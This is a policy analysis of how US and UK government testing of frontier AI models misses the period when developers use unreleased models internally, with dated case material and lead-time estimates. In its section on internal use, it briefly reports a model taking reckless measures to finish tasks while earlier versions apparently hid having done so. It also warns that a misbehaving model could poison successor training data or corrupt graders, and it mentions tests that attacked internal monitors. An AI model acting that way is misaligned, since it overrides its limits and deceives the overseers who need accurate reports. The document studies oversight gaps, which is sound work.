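# What Government Testing of Frontier AI Misses: Models Used Inside the Companies That Build Them

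## Government testing and internal deployment: the background

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom test some of their models, usually before public release, for abilities that could do severe harm, such as hacking or help with biological and chemical weapons. But the developers' own staff use new models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data weeks or months before customers get them, and some of these models are never released. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment.

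### The government bodies

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the testing. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI, according to NIST. It works through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to a NIST page titled with the centre's newest name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in November in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

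The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that it tests leading systems before and after launch. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers that have signed the Act's Code of Practice must describe to the Office how a model has been used, including any use in building or checking other models (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still unclear whether the Act itself applies to a model that only the developer uses.

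### One model from training to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model is a useful example to trace because the company gave dates for several stages that developers usually leave undated. Most of what follows comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests.

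During training, a developer saves copies of the model at various points, called snapshots. Anthropic also kept a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview without safeguards, which lets testers see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Most of the published results come from the final snapshot with safeguards, but some come from earlier snapshots or the helpful-only version. Each test result therefore describes the version tested, and the company's staff may have been using a different one.

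The first people to use a model snapshot are those who test it. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried that it might cause damage once it had access to the company's infrastructure. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) before making an early version widely available to staff. The model passed, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

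Six weeks later, Anthropic released the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, which may use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic decided against general release, the usual last stage, because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

Anthropic gave the model to outside groups, "including government organizations", for tests of hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Its summary of the tests names no organisation and gives no date, so it does not establish whether any government had access to the model by 24 February, when staff began to use it widely.

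Government testers usually get a model after it is in wide use inside the company but before its release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, describes agreements that allow evaluation of models "before they are publicly available". UK AISI's posts for November 2025 include alignment tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Testers typically receive a release candidate, the version that the developer intends to release. The planned release triggers the testing, rather than the start of internal use. There are exceptions, since some of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 covered models that were still unreleased at that date.

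### What counts as internal deployment

Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, use nearly the same words but add that deployment starts when the system performs tasks and generates value. They consider a tool that engineers are still building to be in development.

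Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately break with this. They count a model as internally deployed when its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", whether or not outsiders can also buy it. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

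The two definitions can classify the same model differently, as they do with Mythos Preview. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff were using it widely and no partner programme had been announced, so it counted as internally deployed under both. Partners gained access in April, so the model was no longer exclusive to Anthropic. On a strict reading of the definition that requires exclusivity, it was then no longer internally deployed, even though an Anthropic engineer could have continued the same task on the same systems. Under the definition of Charnock and colleagues, it was still internally deployed.

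The other side could reply that Stix and colleagues write about systems, meaning a model together with such things as its prompts and the databases it draws on. A copy of Mythos Preview connected to Anthropic's codebase is arguably a separate system, which no partner has. Kwon and Casper seem to have something similar in mind, because one of their first examples of internal deployment is Claude Code, a coding tool that Anthropic sells, set up to access the company's private code. This reading brings the two definitions closer together, but someone still has to decide how different an internal set-up must be before it counts as separate.

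The privileged-task definition is also narrower in one respect. Stix and colleagues mention TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool that Meta used only internally, for Instagram and Facebook. The tool meets the exclusivity test but probably falls outside the privileged-task definition, since it served consumer products rather than AI development.

Charnock and colleagues' definition, which includes models that are also on sale, works better for promises about monitoring, permissions or human review, because those matter just as much after a model is released. The exclusive definition is better at identifying models whose abilities outsiders have had little chance to measure. Delaney and colleagues take a middle position, counting all unreleased models plus released ones that staff run with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker filters. Companies that use different definitions will list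 different models, so anyone comparing their statements about "internal use" should first check which definition each company uses.

### Unreleased, deployed, or only under test

Charnock and colleagues propose keeping the phrase "unreleased model" for one that is available only, or almost only, to its developer. The phrase describes who has access to the model. A model is internally deployed when staff rely on it for their work, and under internal test when staff examine it to learn what it can do or how it fails. People confuse these descriptions because a model often fits all three early in its life, but it can easily fit one without the others.

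| Case | Unreleased? | At work inside the company? | Under internal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview during the 24-hour review | Yes | Not yet widely | Yes |
| Mythos Preview in March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial of help with virology protocols | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Code in the hands of Anthropic's engineers | No | Yes | Not necessarily |

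The line between testing and use is especially hard to draw when one model grades another's answers. The grading model is being used for work, even though that work is part of a test, so Charnock and colleagues count model evaluations among the privileged tasks.

The same confusion appears in the literature. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its public launch in 2023. Stix and colleagues describe it as "available internally" during that time. Delaney and colleagues write in their main text that it was "used internally", and in a footnote that the six months were a period of "internal use and safety testing". Neither description shows how much of that time OpenAI spent testing the model and how much it spent using it for work. A promise about internal deployment would have applied for most of the period if OpenAI was mainly using the model for work, but for hardly any of it if OpenAI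 was mainly testing it.

### How internal use differs from public use

Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and usage rules, but researchers inside the company often work with helpful-only versions. Kwon and Casper explain that the company can accept more risk in return for better performance because it controls the environment and its users are employees. In 2025, Stix and colleagues presented weaker internal safeguards as a plausible inference, since outsiders could see almost nothing of what companies actually did.

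Permissions also differ. A customer reaches a model through a metered and logged interface. An internal model may be able to read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, and some employees can rewrite its instructions. Anthropic reported in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that its staff had come to use the model broadly, often with more access to tools and less human interaction than they had allowed earlier models. Anthropic attributed this to the model's unprecedented reliability. It also reported rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in which earlier versions seemed to hide that they had done so.

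Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Delaney and colleagues warn that a misbehaving model, or an employee with bad intentions, could poison the next model's training data or corrupt the automated graders that shape its behaviour. The damage could then build up from one generation to the next and be difficult to detect.

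Outsiders also have little chance to notice any of this. Users, academics, journalists and competitors find faults in a public model whether or not its developer wants them to. Internal use gets no such scrutiny, and governments learn about it largely from what companies choose or are required to tell them.

Government testing can narrow some of these differences. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so a government evaluator may work with something close to what researchers inside the company have. Permissions are much harder to reproduce, because a model on a government test system is cut off from the developer's code and training runs. UK AISI has also tested frontier companies' internal monitors, the systems meant to catch misbehavior by models used inside the company, by attacking them, and it published early lessons in July 2026.

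### Safety frameworks and what it takes to check them

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of capability. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features these documents share. They include conditions for halting deployment or development, and timetables for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Some of the promises also cover internal use.

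Checking a promise of this kind can take more than a test score. Suppose a developer promises to review every new model before staff use it widely. A government evaluator who receives the release candidate six weeks later can measure how well it hacks. The measurement will not show whether the review took place, which snapshot the reviewers looked at, or what the model was allowed to access in the meantime. To check the promise, the evaluator would have needed access to an earlier snapshot, the company's records, or the people who did the review.

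Governments test frontier models, and the value of those tests for what they measure is not in dispute. It remains unclear which promises about internal use government testers have never been able to check because they lacked the right access at the right time.

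## Finding out which models government testers receive

Governments get access to frontier models through several separate arrangements. All of them fit the phrase "pre-release testing", so the phrase alone tells a reader little about whether a given model went to testers, or when. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. What triggers the testing?
2. Who decides that a particular model goes to the testers?
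3. Which risks do the testers look for?
4. Are the terms public?

For internal deployment, the trigger for testing matters most. If a planned release triggers testing, testers may see a model only towards the end of a long period of internal use, and may never see one that the developer plans to keep for itself. Who decides which models are tested determines whether a company could hold one back without breaking any rule. The list of risks tested limits what a good result can prove, since a test of hacking ability provides no evidence about help with biological weapons. If the terms are secret, outsiders cannot know whether they include a clause about internal models.

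### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first such agreements with NIST in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, NIST was to receive each company's "major new models" before and after their public release. Access was therefore tied to public release, and the word "major" left room for judgement about which models counted. According to the briefing, the agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

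Those terms no longer apply. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced at the same time that CAISI and its earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships continue and "reflect updated MOUs". An MOU, or memorandum of understanding, usually records what two parties intend to do and carries no penalty if either fails to do it.

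The current agreements still focus on release. They allow evaluation of models before public release, assessment after deployment, and "other research", which is broad enough to include work on a model that nobody plans to sell. NIST describes developers as providing the models and mentions no power to demand one. The tests stay within CAISI's usual national-security subjects. Staff from other agencies may take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements support testing in classified settings.

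NIST's announcement is a summary of a few paragraphs. It does not specify whether there is a deadline for developers to hand over a model, how early any deadline is, or whether the five companies agreed to the same terms.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 creates a second route for models to reach the government. Security agencies and the Treasury lead it, and NIST has only a consulting role.

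A model that passes a threshold on a classified benchmark of hacking ability becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, which could include operators of critical infrastructure.

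The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, which comes before any public release. Much of the coverage, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describes the 30 days as coming before public release. If public release were the trigger, the government's access period might never have begun for a model such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partners but decided not to release generally.

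Even on the correct reading, the window can miss much of a model's internal use. Mythos Preview went to partners on 7 April 2026, before the order existed. Had the order applied, the 30 days would have started on 8 March at the earliest, 12 days after Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. That window could have started as early as 7 January, well before most staff had access. The cut to 30 days therefore matters for internal deployment, even though the order never mentions internal deployment. Neither window can be applied to a model used only internally, because it has no release date to count back from.

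The NSA's director decides whether a model counts as covered, but the developer decides whether to offer it for testing. While a model exists only on its developer's servers, the NSA cannot run its benchmark on it without the developer's help. The government therefore cannot learn that an internal model passes the threshold unless someone inside the company volunteers the model. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models.

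The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the verdict on each model, so no outside expert can catch an error. The order also sets no criteria for trusted partners. Both weaknesses would remain even if every developer submitted every model on time.

The order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model with ordinary hacking skills and an exceptional ability to automate AI research could fall below the threshold, even though a developer might have more reason to worry about its internal use than about its sale.

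### The framework behind the order

The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers by 1 August 2026. A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official answered that the government has no obligation to broadcast everything unclassified.

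Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those who attended agreed to the proposed arrangement, but this does not show which of them have since submitted a model. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

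The fullest public account of the terms comes from unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either. That could be wider than the order's hacking test or a loose description of it. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. It is unclear how officials would classify a model that is still private but whose developer plans to release it openly.

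Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, rather than early-stage ones. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what customers will get, but it steers testers away from the versions that staff use before release.

Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, with the models held in high-security environments and detailed logs kept of who opens them. It does not specify whose employees. If its sources meant the developer's staff, the framework would restrict internal deployment for a month, which no other published US testing term does. If they meant government staff, the rule would only protect the company's property. The second reading fits the order better, because the order calls for insider-risk and confidentiality protections in connection with government access. The framework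 is secret, so its wording cannot be checked to settle the question.

Other terms may not have been set yet. In early August, an official would not say how the government would disclose results, which metrics it would use or when the arrangement would start, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. Supporters argue that a voluntary scheme now is better than a mandatory one years late, according to the same article.

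The benchmark itself can reasonably be kept secret, since developers could tune models to it and attackers could learn from it. That argument seems to apply less well to the list of participants or the rules on timing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, a coalition asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The next day, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not done so.

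The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Government pressure and the June export-control action

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the US framework is voluntary "in name only". The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gives the argument some support. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that in June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. OpenAI launched it on 9 July after working closely with the government.

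This kind of pressure works because the company wants to sell something. A developer that hopes to launch a model next month has good reason to submit it, whatever the order states about licensing. It has much less reason to submit a model it will only use internally, since the government has no launch to delay. So even if the critics are right, the licensing system they describe would mostly reach models that developers plan to release.

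The export-control action against Anthropic, by contrast, did affect internal use. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5 access* also reports that it applied to foreign staff wherever they were. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, although the directive had not ordered a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026).

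Under US export law, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that the rule can apply when foreign employees use a controlled model indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that sends their requests to it. Since the rule depends on who can use the technology, not on whether it is for sale, it could presumably apply to an unreleased model too.

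The action is therefore the clearest evidence that the US government can restrict what happens inside a frontier developer. But it restricted access by nationality, so an American engineer at Anthropic could have gone on using Mythos 5 with any permissions the company allowed. The reports do not establish whether Anthropic kept the models running for such staff. The action was also not a test, because a ban on access gives the government no copy of a model and no information about how staff use it.

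### The UK's access

Leading developers have voluntarily let UK AISI test models before release, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. This access is not backed by an order comparable to the American one. Developers choose which models AISI tests and when. AISI tests for more kinds of risk than the US order's hacking benchmark covers, including misuse and, as with Claude Opus 4.5, alignment.

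This access also depends on the US government. Politico first reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. The stated aim, also reported in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

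Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also concerned Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Once a model is on general sale, British testers can use it as any customer can, but they lose early access and any special version the developer might have supplied.

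The administration reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph credited lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher describes the access as covering unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters version of the story in the Straits Times, added that OpenAI, Anthropic and the president's representatives had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

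So AISI is now in roughly the same position as before September. Developers may share unreleased models with it but don't have to. Neither account of the reversal establishes whether American testers still test models first. AISI usually tests models before release, but that isn't enough to show that it did so for a model launched in September or early October 2026. That would take a specific statement about the model.

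The current answers to the four questions are these:

| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 and its framework | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Mainly a coming public release; also work after release and "other research" | A planned release to trusted partners | By custom, a coming release |
| Who decides on submission | The developer | The developer; the NSA's director decides whether the model is "covered" | The developer; in September 2026 the White House also intervened |
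| Risks | National security, mainly hacking, biological and chemical threats | Hacking; reports of the framework mention wider national security risks | Dangerous abilities, misuse and alignment |
| Terms | Known from NIST's summary | Order public, benchmark and threshold classified, framework withheld | Known mainly as a voluntary practice |

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and report to a board committee. The accord covers training as well as deployment, which is more of a model's life than any arrangement in the table covers. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes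 no role for government testers and no new regulatory requirement, so the accord is not a fourth arrangement for government testing.

### Whether internal models are really out of reach

At least three pieces of evidence, which differ in strength, indicate that governments sometimes see internal models.

The strongest evidence is NIST's statement in May 2026 that CAISI's evaluations had included "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". This describes completed work, so at least some government testers have examined models that the public could not use. But NIST did not name the models, and "unreleased" could describe several situations. Some may have been release candidates a few days from launch, and others may have been models that a developer tested and then dropped. A model available only to a few selected customers, as Mythos Preview was at the time, might also count as unreleased.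 Companies might have been using any of these models internally when CAISI tested them, but NIST's statement does not establish that they were.

The order's phrase "under development" is weaker evidence, because it describes what developers may do rather than what any of them has done. A developer can ask for a determination without having set a release date, so the provision appears to include a model that staff already use and that customers may never get. But the order does not define the phrase, so a company could argue that a finished model its engineers use daily is no longer under development. Kwon and Casper's definition of internal deployment would support that argument.

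The NSA's deputy director has also said that the agency wants access to "all" models, DiMolfetta reported. Taken literally, that would include every internal model at every developer, but it could equally mean the models of all companies, or all models above the threshold. "Access" is also ambiguous, because intelligence agencies want to use frontier models as well as test them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deputy director was expressing a wish, and three weeks earlier officials had been encouraging companies to send models that were close to release.

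Developers have reasons both to disclose models early and to wait. Axios reported that companies wanted to know early whether models in development would fall under the framework, which makes launches easier to plan. But the Congressional Research Service notes that participants may face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. A company can avoid both problems for an internal-only model by not telling the government about it.

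Suppose three developers each have a powerful new model that their engineers use every day. One asks the government for a determination and submits the current snapshot. Another waits to submit its model until 30 days before its partners get it. The third has no plans to release its model and submits nothing. All three have kept to the published terms of the order, and if they had joined the voluntary framework, all three could truthfully call themselves participants. But government testers would have seen one model early in its internal use, one near the end of its internal-only period, and one not at all.

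The secret terms may be stricter than this. The framework could include a request that companies report internal models above some level of ability, or the renegotiated CAISI agreements could set a date for access that does not depend on release. The terms could also exclude internal-only models. Nobody outside the arrangements can tell which is true, count the internal models the government has tested, or compare the dates of those tests with the dates when staff began using the models. No published term of these testing arrangements requires a developer to submit an internal model, but a government may still have tested one.

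## Finding out what runs inside the companies, and for how long before release

To compare a government test with a model's time inside the company, an outsider needs to know when staff began working with the model and when people outside the company got access. Developers announce when outside access begins but rarely disclose when staff started using the model. Evidence of that earlier date comes from system cards, risk reports, research announcements, press accounts and a few outside assessments, some of which are much more reliable than others.

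### What companies and their staff disclose

System cards are the best source for dates of internal use, when a company chooses to include them. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the date when wide internal use began. The date is probably right, since many employees would notice a false one. But developers write these cards for releases, so a model that never leaves the company usually has none. This source is therefore weakest for the models that government testers are least likely to see.

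Figures on how much staff gain from a model are less reliable. Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated about a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview in an opt-in poll with 130 responses. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered it very unlikely that AI was speeding up all of their work, including meetings and thinking, by that much.

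A risk report is a document in which a developer argues that its models pose an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report cited a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

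The August report shows how much can change between a private version and a public one. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to two.

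That report also goes out of date quickly, because it covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

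Research announcements can reveal that an internal model exists. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) cited an OpenAI model with gold-medal performance at the top international mathematics competition. The model was months away from any planned release, but OpenAI had announced the result. However, companies choose which results to announce, and an impressive score does not show whether engineers use the model at work.

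Outsiders can sometimes infer more from numbers in the companies' announcements. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) fed this figure into several economic models, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The result assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

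Leaks and staff accounts add a little information. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models, though this doesn't show how many were in regular use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This is good evidence that powerful unreleased models exist and that people close to them are worried. It is much weaker evidence of what any one model can do, because the public has no test results to check those fears against.

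All these sources share a problem that Cotra (2026) described in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or disprove. Someone checking a start date therefore has to ask what the company meant by it, since it could be the first day a small research team used the model or the day everyone could.

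### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies have provided most of what the public knows about AI and its risks. One exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself.

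METR placed the equivalent of two to three full-time researchers inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The researchers interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. The data covered released and unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The assessment therefore rests largely on Anthropic's own measurements.

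The main measurement is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. A statistical model uses AI models' benchmark results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. The scores are also less certain for the most capable models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, explains that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered its score.

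METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up closer to 1.3-fold or 3-fold. Based on the AECI alone, METR's best estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

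When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent increase, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

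Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

The most useful part of the assessment for understanding internal deployment is a chart that shows internal snapshots beside public models. Internal snapshots have no release date, so METR used "the date most Anthropic employees could use them" (quoted by Brinton in *If it's not safe for the public*). This rule is sensible because it ignores the days when only a few testers had the model, but it also leaves out any earlier period when a small research team was already using the model for its work, which is when the riskiest tasks might begin. The date also does not show how many people used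 the model, or for what.

Adding recent internal models to the public ones raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but thinks the internal models rule this out.

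### The internal lead in points and months

Brinton used METR's chart to compare, day by day, the best model available to Anthropic's staff with the best one available to the public. The comparison runs from late February 2026, when an early version of Mythos Preview appears on the chart, to late September, when the chart shows a snapshot identified only as "Model 4". The internal model was ahead by an average of about 5 AECI points. Accounting for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn its Fable model raises the average to 5.4, and another variation lowers it to 4.5.

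Anthropic's published scores allow a rough cross-check. The company reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above its earlier trend line, and that Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored about 1 point above the same line. Because the line rose slightly over those nine days, Opus 4.7 was about 4.5 points behind Mythos Preview. The two calculations agree, but both depend on Anthropic's index.

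Dividing the lead in points by the number of points Anthropic gains in a year, then multiplying by 12, gives the lead in months. The result depends heavily on the growth rate used, and Anthropic has reported several.

| Growth rate used | Points a year | Lead of 5 points | Lead of 4.5 to 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 4.4 months | 4.0 to 4.8 months |
| Trend before Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 3.9 months | 3.5 to 4.2 months |
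| Trend from Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 28.8 | 2.1 months | 1.9 to 2.3 months |

The last row fits best because Brinton's period falls within the faster phase. It also matches METR's estimate, since 1.9 times 15.5 is 29.5 points a year. So the best single answer is about two months.

The length of the lead is very uncertain. Multiplying the older rate of 15.5 points a year by METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would make a 5-point lead worth 1.4 to 2.6 months. If Anthropic has not accelerated at all, the older rates apply and give about four months. Anthropic also fitted a trend starting at Claude Opus 4.6, with growth of 67.4 points a year, which would shrink the lead to less than a month. But that fit rests on only two months of progress, and the rate is unlikely to last.

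The conversion also assumes that a point on METR's chart equals a point in Anthropic's earlier documents, which may not hold if the company has changed its benchmarks. The lead also varies around its average, dropping on the day Anthropic releases a strong model and jumping when staff get the next one. The comparison covers only Anthropic's models, so the public may have had a better model from another company.

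### How much of the internal period a 30-day window could cover

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic said wide internal use began on 24 February 2026. Brinton's calculation also uses a late-February start, although METR's data came from Anthropic too. Selected partners became the first outside users on 7 April, after 42 days of wide internal use.

The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 did not exist until June, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview. If it had applied, and Anthropic had submitted the model on the first possible day, the government would have had access for 30 of the 42 days, or 71%.

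If staff use a model for L days before partners get it, the largest possible share is 30 divided by L, or 100% if L is 30 or less. The table shows this share for Mythos Preview and for both ends of the range for Anthropic's average lead, using that lead as the delay between internal use and release. This is roughly right if the company releases its models in order and improves them steadily.

| Case | Days of internal use before release to partners | Most that a 30-day window could cover |
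|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 42 | 71% |
| A delay of 2.1 months | 64 | 47% |
| A delay of 4.4 months | 134 | 22% |
| A model the company never releases | No release date | 0% |

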